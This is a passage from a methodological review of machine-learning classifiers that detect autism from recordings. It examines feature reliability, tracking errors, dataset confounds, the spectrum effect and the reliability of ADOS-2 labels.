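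The 80.9% accuracy given earlier was for whole sessions of about 42 minutes. With ten minutes of footage, accuracy was about 70%. If ten minutes had a reliability of 0.5, the formulas above would predict a smaller fall, to about 75%. Chance could explain the difference between 70% and 75% in a test of 68 children. Another possible reason is that Spearman–Brown applies only to comparable footage, and ten minutes of bubbles and balloons in an ADOS session may bring out different behaviour from ten minutes at a table.

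Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying activity level related movement features of children with ASD*, compared movement features from 52 ADOS recordings with clinicians' ratings of how active each child was. Features from the table activities, which lasted about 12 minutes in total, correlated with the ratings at up to 0.67. For balloon play and bubble play, which lasted about three minutes each, the correlations stayed below 0.5. Jin and colleagues suggest that length is part of the reason, and a joint-attention task of about one minute did produce many extreme values. But the clinicians had rated whether children could sit or stand still when expected to, which is easier to see at a table than while a child is chasing bubbles. Because the activities differed in both length and type, the study can't separate the two effects.

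### Consistent answers and correct answers

Kojovic and colleagues also checked whether different parts of a recording were classified the same way. For half of the autistic children, every randomly chosen ten-minute segment received the same classification. The researchers take this as support for automated identification from short videos.

A useful tool needs this kind of consistency, but a program can easily be consistent without being accurate. A program that always answers "autistic" is perfectly consistent. So is one that responds to a child's size or the camera's position, which stay the same throughout a session. The segments also came from the same 42-minute recording, and two random ten-minute segments have about a 50% chance of overlapping. Agreement between recordings from different days would be better evidence, but the results would still have to be compared with the diagnosis.

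The second test set in the study has a related weakness, because all 101 recordings were of autistic children. The network classified 80.2% of them correctly, which is its sensitivity, although Kojovic and colleagues call it accuracy and cite it as a sign of the model's stability. The program that labels every child autistic would have scored 100%. The result is still useful because 81 correct out of 101 gives a 95% interval of 71% to 87%, much narrower than the interval from the 34 autistic children in the first test set.

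Gaze measurements can be consistent and still diagnose autism poorly. Keles, Kliemann and colleagues (2022), in *Atypical gaze patterns in autistic adults*, used an eye tracker to record 48 autistic adults and 105 controls as they watched two episodes of a television comedy. Each of the two sites tested people from both groups. They computed four features, including the share of time spent looking at faces and at eyes, and compared separate ten-minute stretches of viewing. People who looked at faces a lot in one stretch tended to do so in the other. The correlations were above 0.635 for all four features and did not differ significantly between autistic people and controls. Shorter stretches gave lower correlations, as expected.

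Gaze was distinctive enough to identify some individuals. Using eight features, the researchers correctly matched gaze in one episode to the same person's gaze in the other for 17 of the 48 autistic participants. Random matching would get about one right. But a classifier that used the four features to tell autistic people from controls was only 61.8% accurate, barely above the 60.7% that a classifier with no information would exceed 5% of the time.

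The groups overlapped too much for time spent looking at faces to separate them well. In the first episode, autistic participants looked at faces for 77.4% of the time they were watching the screen, compared with 80.7% for controls, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. A classifier using only that feature, with its threshold halfway between the group means, would have a balanced accuracy of about Φ(0.62/2), or 62%. Removing all measurement error would help little. If ten minutes of viewing has a reliability of 0.635, a 22-minute episode has a reliability of about 0.79, so the error-free difference would be 0.62/√0.79, or 0.70 standard deviations, and the balanced accuracy would be about 64%.

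Keles and colleagues trained and tested the classifier 10,000 times on different stretches of viewing and different groups of participants. It misclassified 22 of the 48 autistic adults more than three-quarters of the time, and classified only 15 correctly that often. Some autistic people look at a television comedy much as other people do, and longer recordings would show the same thing. The participants were adults with IQs in the normal range watching a screen, so autistic toddlers in live play may differ more from other toddlers.

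### Errors in speech and movement features

A classifier that uses ordinary recordings depends on software to extract its features, and two programs can give very different values for what should be the same feature. Chowdhury and Romero (2025), in *Can We Trust Machine Learning?*, ran two widely used speech tools, OpenSMILE and Praat, with default settings on the same ADOS-2 recordings of 29 adolescents, 14 of them autistic. All five features they computed, including average pitch, loudness and speech rate, differed significantly between the tools.

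Speech rate differed most, averaging 5.78 syllables a second with OpenSMILE and 54.12 with Praat. Adults usually speak at four to six syllables a second, so the Praat figure is impossible. The researchers used Praat to count syllables from changes in loudness, and they suggest that silences and clipped audio upset the count. The OpenSMILE figure is more plausible but wasn't a direct count either. They estimated it from the number of voiced segments, assuming that each contained 1.5 words.

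Autistic and typically developing adolescents differed in speech rate during an activity about a cartoon and in pitch variability during a construction task, but only when measured with Praat, the tool that gave the impossible values. A researcher using only one tool could therefore have published either a group difference or no difference from the same recordings, depending on the tool. Both differences may well be due to chance, since five features in 14 activities make 70 comparisons, and random data would produce three or four differences at the usual 5% level.

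Chowdhury and Romero then trained random forests on the features from each activity. They tested one adolescent at a time, so when that adolescent was autistic, every "autistic" answer was automatically right. This is why many of their values for precision, the share of "autistic" answers that are right, are exactly 1. Balanced accuracy, which is more informative, ranged from 39% to 56% across the activities and tools, so neither set of features could distinguish the groups.

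Movement features depend on how often the software samples the video. If a hand flaps three times a second and the software looks at two frames a second, it will catch the hand up, then down, then up again, as if it were flapping once a second. To follow a regular movement, the software needs more than two samples per cycle, or more than six a second in this case. (In Yu and colleagues' study, the frame rate could change the value of a gaze feature in a similar way.)

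Mondal and Washington (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Frame Rate in Sequence-Based Classification*, tested how frame rate affects the recognition of hand flapping in 50 internet videos from a collection of children's repetitive movements. They trained two kinds of neural network designed for sequences, an LSTM and a GRU, on body position, using every frame, every 5th, 15th, 30th or 45th frame, or a single frame out of 90. Both networks appeared to do best with every 15th frame, when the LSTM was 97.5% accurate and the GRU 98.75%.

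The GRU's published accuracy of 98.75% is almost certainly a mistake, because its precision was 81.08% and its recall 75%. The other 11 results all fit a test set of 80 items, 40 with flapping and 40 without. In such a set, the GRU's precision and recall mean that it correctly identified 30 of the 40 flapping items and wrongly flagged seven of the others. Its accuracy would therefore be 63 out of 80, or 78.75%, so the first digit of the published figure is probably wrong. With that correction, the GRU did best with every fifth frame, at 95%. The LSTM classified two more of the 80 items correctly with every 15th frame than with every fifth or 30th.

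It is also unclear what the 80 items were. They can't be whole videos, because a fifth of 50 videos is ten, and Mondal and Washington don't mention keeping each child's material on one side of the split. They also tested on a single split without confidence intervals, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a best sampling rate. The networks reached 81% accuracy from one frame, which may be the most interesting result. A single frame contains no movement, so the networks must have relied partly on posture, such as raised arms, and might not distinguish flapping from reaching for a shelf.

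### Replacing uncertain features with human ratings

If poor features limit a classifier's performance, better ones should improve it. Rasool and Washington (2026) tested this on 100 home videos, 50 of autistic and 50 of neurotypical children, recorded with a phone game called GuessWhat. Software classified the children's facial expressions in 1,000 frames into seven emotions. When the software's confidence was low or it returned no label, the researchers used the judgement of trained crowd workers instead.

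With the strictest setting, people replaced the software's answer in 597 of the 1,000 frames. The AUC was 0.54 with automatic features only and 0.76 with the human replacements. If the videos are independent, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.43 to 0.65 and 0.67 to 0.85, so chance in the choice of videos is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

Most likely, the faces contained useful information that the software failed to extract. Home videos are often dark or blurred, and developers have mostly trained emotion software on the faces of neurotypical adults. But crowd workers may respond to more than the emotion they are asked to name, and some of the useful information could have come from that extra impression. Rasool and Washington call their findings exploratory and say the results do not isolate the effect of the human replacements. Performance also rose and fell at intermediate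 settings, and mean sensitivity was only 0.66 at the strictest setting.

An AUC of 0.54 is a poor result for fully automatic analysis. Another study of home play videos, by Varma and colleagues, did little better using gaze, a different kind of feature. Its preliminary accuracy was 60%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for tracking social behaviours*.

### Tracking that fails more often in one group

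Random tracking errors that are equally common in both groups make a feature less reliable, so the groups look more alike. Errors that are more common in one group can create a false difference between them.

Suppose autistic and non-autistic children both look at the examiner exactly half the time. The software loses track of the face in 10% of frames for the non-autistic children and 30% for the autistic children, perhaps because they move more. The researcher has to decide whether to count the lost frames as "not looking" or leave them out. The table gives the measured looking time, with the non-autistic group first.

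| Treatment of lost frames | Face lost at random | Face lost only when child looks away |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as not looking | 45% and 35% | 50% and 50% |
| Left out | 50% and 50% | 56% and 71% |

Counting lost frames as "not looking" is right when the child has looked away from the examiner. When the face is lost for another reason, it can make autistic children seem to look less, by ten percentage points in this example. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that false difference alone gives an AUC of 0.68. Leaving lost frames out avoids this error, but it can make the same children seem to look more if they had looked away. In a real recording, the face is probably lost for both reasons, and the researcher can't tell from the feature alone which error is larger.

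Longer recordings don't remove errors that stay the same throughout a session. If a child's glasses cause errors in the software's measurements, they do so in every minute, and the errors become part of the child's long-run average. The feature can therefore look very reliable. Cross-validation doesn't detect these errors either.

Even a dedicated eye tracker can lose more data from autistic participants than from controls. Keles and colleagues excluded anyone whose gaze data were missing for more than half of an episode. This removed nine of the 58 autistic adults who had watched both episodes (16%), but only two of the 108 controls (2%). Data were missing either because the tracker had lost the eyes or because the person was looking away from the screen, so some of the gaps reflected the participants' behaviour. Excluding these participants was sensible, but the results apply only to autistic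 adults whom the equipment can track.

In video of young children, other people are a common cause of errors in software that tracks joints. Jin and colleagues checked up to 100 images from each of their ADOS recordings and found that the software had placed the child's joints on somebody else in 2.6% of them on average. The rate ranged from 0 to 13% across recordings and was highest in those where a parent sometimes blocked the view of the child. If autistic children spend more of the session on a parent's lap, their movement features will contain more of the parent's movement. All 52 children in the study had been referred for an autism assessment, so it can't show whether the error rate differs between groups.

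Researchers can check fairly easily whether tracking fails more often in one group. They can report the share of lost frames for each group and train a classifier on that share alone. If this classifier separates the groups about as well as one trained on the full set of features, the full set's accuracy may come from differences in tracking. Comparing the software's output with human ratings on a few minutes of video from each group would also show whether its errors differ in direction between groups.

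Filtering out bad recordings moves the problem to the selection of videos. Huynh, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder*, started with more than 3,000 GuessWhat videos from 382 children and kept 688 that had adequate quality and usable features. Their results describe fewer than a quarter of the videos that families made. This filtering is more likely to exclude children who won't stay in front of the camera, and their parents may be the ones who want an answer about autism.

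## How comparison groups and recording conditions inflate accuracy

Suppose a hospital films autistic children against a blue wall and a university films the comparison group against a white one. A classifier that relies on wall color will do very well in nested cross-validation, because each held-out child was filmed against the same wall as the rest of their group. It will be useless in a clinic that films every child against the same wall. A confound is any difference between the groups, other than autism, that a classifier can use in this way, and a model that relies on one has learned a shortcut. The camera, the examiner, and the participants' sex, age and language level can all be confounds.

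Even when all participants are recorded under the same conditions, a study can overstate a classifier's clinical accuracy if the comparison group consists of typically developing volunteers. Clinicians have to distinguish autism from conditions that resemble it, which is harder. Researchers call the resulting drop in performance in the clinic the spectrum effect, and cross-validation doesn't reveal it.

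### Shortcuts in PTSD interviews

The clearest test of how much a video classifier can gain from shortcuts concerns post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), not autism, and uses public videos instead of clinical recordings. *Is It PTSD or the Production?* (Rizwan, Khan and Kamran, 2026) examines a collection of 634 interviews that researchers often use to develop PTSD classifiers. Half show people who have publicly disclosed having PTSD. Most of those come from two series of veterans' testimonials and from news clips, while most of the controls come from celebrity interviews by magazines such as *GQ* and *Vanity Fair*.

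None of the PTSD videos has a resolution of 480p or 1080p, but 266 of the 317 control videos do. A rule that labels videos with those two resolutions "control" and all others "PTSD" would have a balanced accuracy of 92% without using any of the videos' content.

Rizwan and colleagues trained face models and compared them with simple classifiers given no images of the person. One used only file metadata (resolution, frame rate, length and bitrate). Another used only the background left after software cut the whole person out of each frame. To make the test harder, they first used videos from sources absent from the training data, then looked at only the 134 of those videos on which the metadata happened to be no help. The table gives the AUC.

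| Input | New people, familiar sources | New sources | New sources, balanced metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| File metadata | 0.986 | 0.835 | 0.505 |
| Background without the person | 0.945 | 0.876 | 0.681 |
| Face models | 0.93 to 0.96 | 0.84 to 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Interviewee's voice | 0.990 | 0.959 | 0.886 |
| Transcript | 0.998 | 0.974 | 0.923 |

In the first column, which is how most studies would test a model, an AUC of 0.95 from faces looks excellent until one sees that an empty chair does as well. Adding the face to the background raised the AUC by only 0.002. Reducing all the videos to a similar resolution and compression made no difference to the background classifier, so it must have used the scene and the framing. (The face filled 45% of the picture's height in PTSD videos and 28% in the others.)

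The fall to about 0.7 in the last column doesn't measure the shortcut's effect exactly. Those videos also came from unfamiliar sources, where even a model that had learned real signs of PTSD would probably lose some accuracy. With 48 PTSD videos and 86 controls, an AUC of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.80. The subset was balanced only for metadata, and its PTSD videos still had larger faces and more speakers.

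Voice and transcript classifiers held up much better, but that may be because of what people were talking about. The transcript classifier still reached 0.933 after the researchers deleted words about diagnosis, trauma, treatment and military service, but deleting those words leaves many other differences between an interview about someone's hardest years and one about their favourite things. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that this collection can't be used to separate signs of PTSD in faces and voices from the effects of how people made the videos, though they don't rule out that such signs exist.

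Recordings of ADOS-2 sessions resemble one another much more than veterans' testimonials resemble celebrity interviews, so shortcuts in autism research may be weaker, though they can still be strong. The closest example in autism research is probably the micro-expression study by Ruan and colleagues, in which covering the middle of the face barely reduced accuracy from 97.3%.

### Running the same checks on autism recordings

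A research team could start with a table that counts autistic and non-autistic participants for each site, room, camera, examiner and year of filming. Any row with participants from only one group is a warning. The team would then train simple classifiers on information that should not reveal autism, using the same division of participants as for the main model:

- the file metadata
- the background with everyone cut out of it, or a few seconds of the empty room
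- the participant's age, sex and IQ or language level
- the examiner's movements and speech, without the participant's.

If a classifier given only the room, the recording length or the examiner does about as well as the main model, the main model's accuracy is not evidence that it has recognised autistic behaviour. Recording length partly reflects behaviour, though, because a distressed child may end a session early. Examiners also react to the participant, so a classifier given only footage of the examiner may be detecting the examiner's impression of the participant. That is a different fault from recognising a room, but it would make the tool less useful, since clinics want it to add to the examiner's judgement.

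*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) describes *G-AUDIT*, a method that ranks such attributes by how much they would help to predict the label and how easily a model could detect them in the data. An attribute can act as a shortcut only if it is both predictive and detectable. The month of filming is harmless, even if it differs between groups, when nothing in the recording reveals it. In photographs of skin lesions, however, the height and width of the image can act as a proxy for the camera or the clinic.

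These checks are better at showing that a dataset is flawed than that it is sound, particularly when it is small. With 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic participants, a check that finds an AUC of 0.5 has a confidence interval of about 0.32 to 0.68, so it could miss a fairly useful shortcut. The team may also not think of the right check. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026), which tested whether labels could be recovered from non-diagnostic information in public mammography datasets, explicitly rejects treating a pass as a certificate of quality.

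### Labels that follow the source

One widely used autism dataset contains more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces, half labelled autistic. A retired engineer made it in 2019 by downloading pictures from websites about autism, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*. The children are unidentified, so nobody can confirm who is autistic, and their families probably never agreed to the pictures being used in research. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cite a version of the dataset. The publisher Springer Nature has retracted 38 works that relied on it, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*.

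The pictures of autistic children came from autism websites and the others from elsewhere on the internet, so each picture's label matches its source, as in the PTSD videos. Even if every diagnosis were confirmed, a network could learn to recognize the kind of photograph people put on an autism charity's website.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. Schuler and Schuler (2026) show this in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* with 5,814 scans of mouse skulls from 23 studies. Some studies supplied only normal mice, some only mutant mice, and some both. A neural network that classified scans as normal or mutant reached an AUC of 0.927. Its accuracy on the balanced test set was 87.2%, but a classifier given only the study each mouse came from got 87.4%.

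The network misclassified only 4% of normal mice as mutants when they came from studies without mutants, but 68% when they came from studies that also supplied mutants. Within the nine studies that supplied both normal and mutant mice to the test set, the AUC was 0.729.

A second network had to identify the mutated gene, and many of its mistakes confused closely related genes. The related genes came from the same study, so a network that recognised only the study and the breed of mouse would make the same mistakes without having learned anything about anatomy. Similarly, an autism classifier's scores could rise with severity because it recognises the hospital that sees the more severe cases. Plausible errors and sensible correlations are therefore weak evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts.

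### How typical volunteers make the task easier

The spectrum effect can occur even when the recordings have no faults. Suppose a classifier gives each child a score, and scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 2 for autistic children, 0 for typical volunteers and 1 for children with other conditions, who share some autistic behaviours. A researcher who compares autistic children only with the volunteers will set the threshold at 1, midway between those two groups' averages.

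| Comparison group | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical volunteers | 1 | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Children with other conditions | 1 | 84% | 50% | 0.76 |
| Children with other conditions | 1.5 | 69% | 69% | 0.76 |

The 84% in the first row is correct for volunteers, and testing more of them wouldn't change it. In a clinic, the same classifier at the same threshold mislabels half of the children who aren't autistic. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. If the study recruited children with unmistakable autism, and autistic children in the clinic score 1.5 on average instead of 2, sensitivity at the first threshold also falls, from 84% to 69%.

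### Interviews with 56 autistic and 38 other patients

Koehler, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying autism in a clinical population based on motion synchrony*, tried the harder task with recordings from a hospital in South Korea. They used an average of seven minutes of seated conversation from the ADOS-2 sessions of 94 children and young adults. Software measured movement by counting how many pixels changed from frame to frame around each person's head and upper body. They then calculated how closely the participant's and examiner's movements followed each other, and trained a support vector machine on 25 features using nested cross-validation.

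The balanced accuracy was 63.4%. A preprint with the same title by Koehler, Dong and colleagues (2023) reports that the classifier correctly classified 43 of the 56 autistic participants and 19 of the 38 others. Its specificity was therefore 50%, the same as random guessing. The approximate 95% interval for balanced accuracy is 54% to 73%, so the features probably contain some information about autism, though not enough to help a clinician.

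Only 24 of the 38 had another condition, most often ADHD, though the abstract describes all of them as patients with other psychiatric diagnoses. Twelve were typically developing, including eight siblings of autistic people, and the other two had traits of autism without the full diagnosis. The paper doesn't break down the results by condition, so the specificity for the 24 with another condition could be higher or lower than 50%.

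Two of the features cast doubt on whether the classifier measures synchrony. More movement by the examiner made a classification of autism more likely. Koehler and colleagues suggest that examiners may write more notes when a participant behaves unusually. If so, the classifier was relying partly on movements that reflected the examiner's opinion. More movement by the participant made a classification of autism less likely, perhaps because ten of the comparison group had ADHD. That rule could fail in a clinic that sees fewer restless patients and more anxious ones.

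The same Munich-led group reported 79.5% when the comparison group was non-autistic volunteers. In that study, *Machine learning classification of autism spectrum disorder based on reciprocity*, Koehler, Dong and colleagues (2024) filmed 28 autistic and 60 non-autistic adults talking in pairs. The difference between 79.5% and 63.4% can't be attributed to the spectrum effect alone, because the higher figure came from facial expressions, which the hospital's side-on cameras could not capture. The table compares the features and adds the earlier study by Georgescu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the later ones.

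| Study | Comparison group | Features | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital interviews | Mostly other patients | Head and body movement | 63.4% |
| Conversations in pairs | Volunteers | Facial synchrony | 79.5% |
| Conversations in pairs | Volunteers | Head synchrony | 62.1% |
| Conversations in pairs | Volunteers | Body synchrony | 56.7% |
| Conversations in pairs | Volunteers | Coordination of own head and body | 44.2% |
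| Georgescu and colleagues | Volunteers | Coordination of own head and body | 75.9% |

Classifiers that used head or body movement did no better against volunteers than against patients. The studies also differ in ways other than their comparison groups. The conversation study labelled pairs rather than individuals, so a non-autistic person talking to an autistic one counted as part of an autistic pair. Classifying people by their own diagnosis worked less well. The results in the last two rows are more than 30 points apart, even though both studies used the same kind of feature and comparison group. This may be partly because participants in the later study had to keep one hand still in their lap. Differences that large between small studies could easily hide a spectrum effect or create a false one.

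### Telling autism from ADHD

A better way to look for the spectrum effect is to compare the same autistic children with both typical children and children with another condition. Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children*, did this with SenseToKnow, a tablet app that records a child's face during short films and a bubble-popping game. Their 183 participants, aged 3 to 8, were 41 typical children, 48 with ADHD, 53 with autism and 41 with both.

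Some features seem to separate autism from ADHD. One measures how well a child's gaze follows whoever is speaking in a film. It averaged 0.46 in typical children and 0.47 in those with ADHD, but 0.31 in autistic children and 0.36 in those with both conditions. Other features also differ between typical children and those with ADHD. During films without social content, typical children faced the screen 92.6% of the time, those with ADHD 87.3% and those with both conditions 85.1%. A classifier trained only on autistic and typical children could use this second feature, and would then tend to classify children with ADHD as autistic.

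In a regression that accounted for both diagnoses and age, autism was associated with 21 of the 23 features after correction for multiple tests, and ADHD with none. This is the best evidence so far that video measurements can reflect something more specific than a general developmental difference, but it concerns group averages. The published means and standard deviations imply that the gaze-following feature alone would separate autism from ADHD with a balanced accuracy of about 67%. Combining features should do better, but this study, which Aikat and colleagues did not design for classifying individual children, can't show how much better. Princeton Engineering's headline, *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* (2026), makes a stronger claim than the paper does. Princeton Engineering reports that the team is working with the FDA to develop the app as a diagnostic tool.

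The groups also differed in developmental quotient, a score for a child's level of development relative to age, which averaged 83 in the autism group and 108 in the ADHD group. By the same calculation as for gaze, classifying children by this score alone would give a balanced accuracy of about 71%, slightly more than the gaze feature. Aikat and colleagues did not adjust for the score because it was so closely tied to autism in their sample, and they acknowledge that it may explain some of the differences. Whether or not a child is autistic, one who understands less of a film may well follow the speakers less closely.

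In *Overlap and Differences of Autism and ADHD*, Silvan, Di Martino and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 2,341 people aged 5 to 22, enough to adjust for more variables. All participants had watched the same short film and answered the same questions. Children with more hyperactive traits used a less varied vocabulary, but age and IQ explained this. More movement was associated with hyperactive ADHD and not with autism, which fits how the hospital classifier behaved. Autistic participants told the story in less typical detail and had higher, louder and breathier voices.

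These differences were small. The largest vocal difference that Silvan and colleagues report is 0.13, which they describe as a difference in standard deviations. A feature like that would have a balanced accuracy of only about 53% on its own. Detecting such a small difference reliably takes thousands of participants. If a study of 40 people reports a large difference in the same feature, that difference more likely comes from a confound or chance variation in the sample.

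### Matching

The most direct way to remove a confound is to match the groups. If both have the same mix of ages and sexes, recognising age or sex doesn't help a classifier tell them apart. But each additional characteristic divides the sample further. Two sexes, three age bands, three language levels and two recording rooms make 36 combinations. A study with 80 participants has about two people for each, and many combinations will contain people from only one group or nobody.

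Small studies often match groups on one or two characteristics and report no significant differences on the others. But with so few participants, even a large difference can fail to reach significance. In the conversation study, 18 of the 28 autistic adults were women, compared with 26 of the 60 others, and this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.11). Yet calling every woman autistic and every man non-autistic would have given a balanced accuracy of about 60% for individual diagnosis. The groups counted as matched on age (p = 0.10), although the autistic adults were almost six years older on average.

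Matching can also make a sample less realistic. To match autistic children to typical children on IQ, researchers usually have to leave out autistic children with intellectual disability, so the study doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy for them. Matching on age and IQ also doesn't reduce the spectrum effect, because the comparison group still consists of typical children.

### Statistical adjustment

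Researchers can adjust for a variable such as age without excluding any participants. They estimate how a feature changes with age and subtract the part that age predicts. Koehler and colleagues did this with the hospital recordings, whose participants ranged from 5 to 28 years old, and afterwards the classifier's scores had almost no correlation with age. But the usual method removes only a straight-line relationship. If movement falls steeply in childhood and then levels off, some of the effect of age will remain.

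Adjustment also uses up information. If r is the correlation between the label and the confound, n participants give about as precise an estimate of the difference due to autism as

n(1 − r²)

participants would without the confound. For a study of 60 people, that is 45 when r is 0.5 and only 11 when r is 0.9. When r is 1, nothing is left. This is the situation in Yu and colleagues' study, where site and diagnosis coincide. If autism changes a feature by a and the site changes it by b, the data reveal only the sum a + b, and no calculation can divide it.

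More elaborate training methods have the same limit. Rizwan and colleagues tried two, one of which penalises a network for using anything that identifies the source. Neither changed the AUC by more than 0.014 on the harder tests. Eleven of the 13 sources contained only one label, so a network that used nothing specific to the source would have lost most of what predicted the label.

Some characteristics are hard to adjust for even with plenty of data, because they may be part of the condition. Delayed language can be a confound when the aim is to recognise autism in a child who speaks fluently, but it is also common in autistic children, so adjusting for it could remove real signs of autism. Reporting results with and without the adjustment, as Silvan and colleagues did for IQ, at least shows how much the adjustment changes them.

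### Holding out whole sites

Testing on a site that supplied no training data prevents a classifier from raising its accuracy by learning that site's background, such as its wallpaper. This works only if the site has both autistic and comparison participants. If everyone there is autistic, the test can measure sensitivity but not specificity, and removing the site may take most of the autistic participants out of training. In the mouse data, each mutated gene appeared in only one study, so a network trained without that study would have had no examples of the gene it was supposed to identify.

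Testing at new sites also fails to detect shortcuts that sites share. The PTSD background classifier still had an AUC of 0.876 on new sources because celebrity interviews look much alike. If every autism team films patients in a hospital and volunteers in a university laboratory, a classifier that tells hospitals from laboratories will appear accurate at each new site.

Few small studies can use the method properly. With three sites of 20 participants, each test has perhaps ten autistic people and ten others, and the three results give little indication of how much accuracy would vary across 50 clinics. Comparing participants within a site is also useful because they share the same camera and room, but the groups soon become very small. Within single mouse studies, Schuler and Schuler often had only two to seven normal animals to test on, out of a collection of thousands.

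A small team can do more about confounds before filming than afterwards. It can film everyone referred for an assessment in the same room, with the same camera, before anyone knows the diagnosis. The equipment then can't differ systematically between the groups, and the comparison group consists of people whom a clinic has to distinguish from autistic patients. Age, sex and language level may still differ, but they are easy to document.

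## What a label from one assessment can and cannot teach

Even if a team films everyone referred for an assessment in the same room, it still has to decide what each recording's label represents. The label can stand for autism itself, a best-estimate clinical diagnosis, an ADOS-2 classification or the score on one ADOS-2 item. A classifier learns to reproduce whichever label it is given, even if the researchers call the result autism detection.

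### What each kind of label leaves out

No test can confirm autism, so the best available label for a recording is a best-estimate diagnosis, and clinicians sometimes disagree. Rice and colleagues cite studies in which community diagnoses differed from best-estimate diagnoses for a quarter of the children. "Not autistic" labels can be especially doubtful. In a study by Penner and colleagues, reported by the medical news site MDedge, a team of specialists agreed with 89% of general paediatricians' autism diagnoses but with only 60% of their decisions that a child was not autistic.

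An ADOS-2 classification leaves out developmental history and behaviour at home and school, and according to the ADOS-2 manual, clinicians' own judgement should overrule it. The classification also depends on which cut-off researchers choose. In *Sensitivity and Specificity of Common Autism Diagnostic Instruments for Early School-Aged Children*, the ADOS-2 missed two autistic children with the lower "autism spectrum" cut-off and 13 with the higher "autism" cut-off.

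Some autistic people learn to conceal their traits, for example by forcing themselves to look at people's faces. A clinician may discover this by asking about childhood or how exhausting conversations are, but the ADOS-2 score reflects only what the examiner sees. *Analysis of Race and Sex Bias in the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule* cites a study by Lai and colleagues in which 20% of autistic women met the ADOS criteria, compared with 58% of autistic men. Concealment could explain part of that gap, but so could milder traits among the women in the study. Either way, a classifier trained on ADOS labels would be trained to label most of those women as not autistic.

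An item score also leaves out the rest of the session. Yu and colleagues' gaze study used the item for unusual eye contact, which examiners score as either 0 or 2. A shy person without autism can score 2 and an autistic person can score 0, and both scores may be correct.

### How well examiners agree

In *The objectivity of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS) in naturalistic clinical settings*, Zander, Willfors and colleagues (2015) measured agreement among ordinary users of the ADOS. Fifteen clinicians from 13 Swedish clinics scored recordings of 40 children and adolescents, 28 of them autistic, with five clinicians scoring each recording. All the clinicians had taken the basic two-and-a-half-day workshop, but only three had reached the standard required for research.

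The reliability of the total score was 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the module. These values sound excellent, but they describe the average of five clinicians' scores, while a training label usually comes from one examiner. The Spearman–Brown formula, run backwards, gives a rough estimate for one examiner. If the average of five has reliability R, a single score has reliability

R / (5 − 4R)

| Score | Average of five clinicians | One clinician, estimated |
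|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.85 to 0.92 | 0.53 to 0.70 |
| Unusual eye contact | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.49 to 0.57 |
| Typical (median) item | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.36 to 0.49 |

For single items, the reliability of five clinicians' average rating ranged from 0.23 for anxiety to 0.94 for language level, both in Module 1. Yu and colleagues chose unusual eye contact, which was one of the more reliable items in every module.

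Two clinicians gave the same classification, autism spectrum or not, 74.5% of the time. If each clinician departs from the majority view in a share e of cases, independently of the others, two of them agree with a probability of

(1 − e)² + e²

An agreement of 74.5% gives an error rate, e, of 15%. (The average would be higher if the errors were concentrated in difficult cases.) A program that always gave the answer most clinicians would give could therefore match one clinician's labels only about 85% of the time. For unusual eye contact in Module 4, where exact agreement was 78%, the same calculation gives an error rate of 13%.

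The clinicians were often inconsistent about the cases a clinic most needs help with. They were consistent about 10 of the 13 children with autistic disorder, the most clear-cut diagnosis at the time. They were consistent about only 2 of the 9 with PDD-NOS, a former diagnosis for people who met some of the criteria, and 2 of the 8 with ADHD. Agreement rose to 86% when the PDD-NOS and ADHD groups were excluded.

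Research examiners agree more often. Zander and colleagues cite figures from the ADOS-2 manual of 92% to 98% agreement on classification for Modules 1 to 3. Those examiners had thorough training and met every week to compare scores, but they also scored very few people who weren't autistic, so their higher agreement can't be attributed entirely to training.

Examiners who watch the same recording can also agree about behaviour that would look different a few weeks later. In *Adaptation and Validation of the ADOS-2, Polish Version*, agreement between examiners on repetitive behaviour in Module 3 was 0.97, but the correlation between two sessions was only 0.54. For children aged five and over in Module 2, the figures were 0.97 and 0.41. Total scores were steadier, with correlations between sessions of 0.71 to 0.95. A label for repetitive behaviour from one session is therefore a weak guide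 to the person's usual behaviour, even if the examiner scores it carefully.

### How often the ADOS-2 matches a clinical diagnosis

One study directly tested how much the ADOS-2 changes a diagnosis. Forty specialist doctors at eight clinics, seven in the United States and one in Austria, assessed 349 children under six with suspected autism. The doctors first diagnosed each child from the child's history, an examination, observation and any other test results. They then received the ADOS-2 result and diagnosed the child again.

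| First diagnosis | Autistic after ADOS-2 | Not autistic after ADOS-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 232 | 17 |
| Not autistic | 18 | 82 |

The diagnosis stayed the same for 314 children, or 90%. The researchers concluded that specialists of this kind generally don't need the ADOS-2 to diagnose young children. But the same doctor made both diagnoses, and people tend to stand by their first opinion, so two independent diagnoses would probably agree less often.

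The ADOS-2 result matched the second diagnosis for 322 children (92%), but the doctors had seen that result before they made the second diagnosis. If all 35 changes of diagnosis were made to agree with the ADOS-2 result, which is likely but not reported, it matched the first diagnosis for only 287 children (82%). Many published figures for the accuracy of the ADOS-2 have this problem because the clinicians took its result into account when making the diagnosis.

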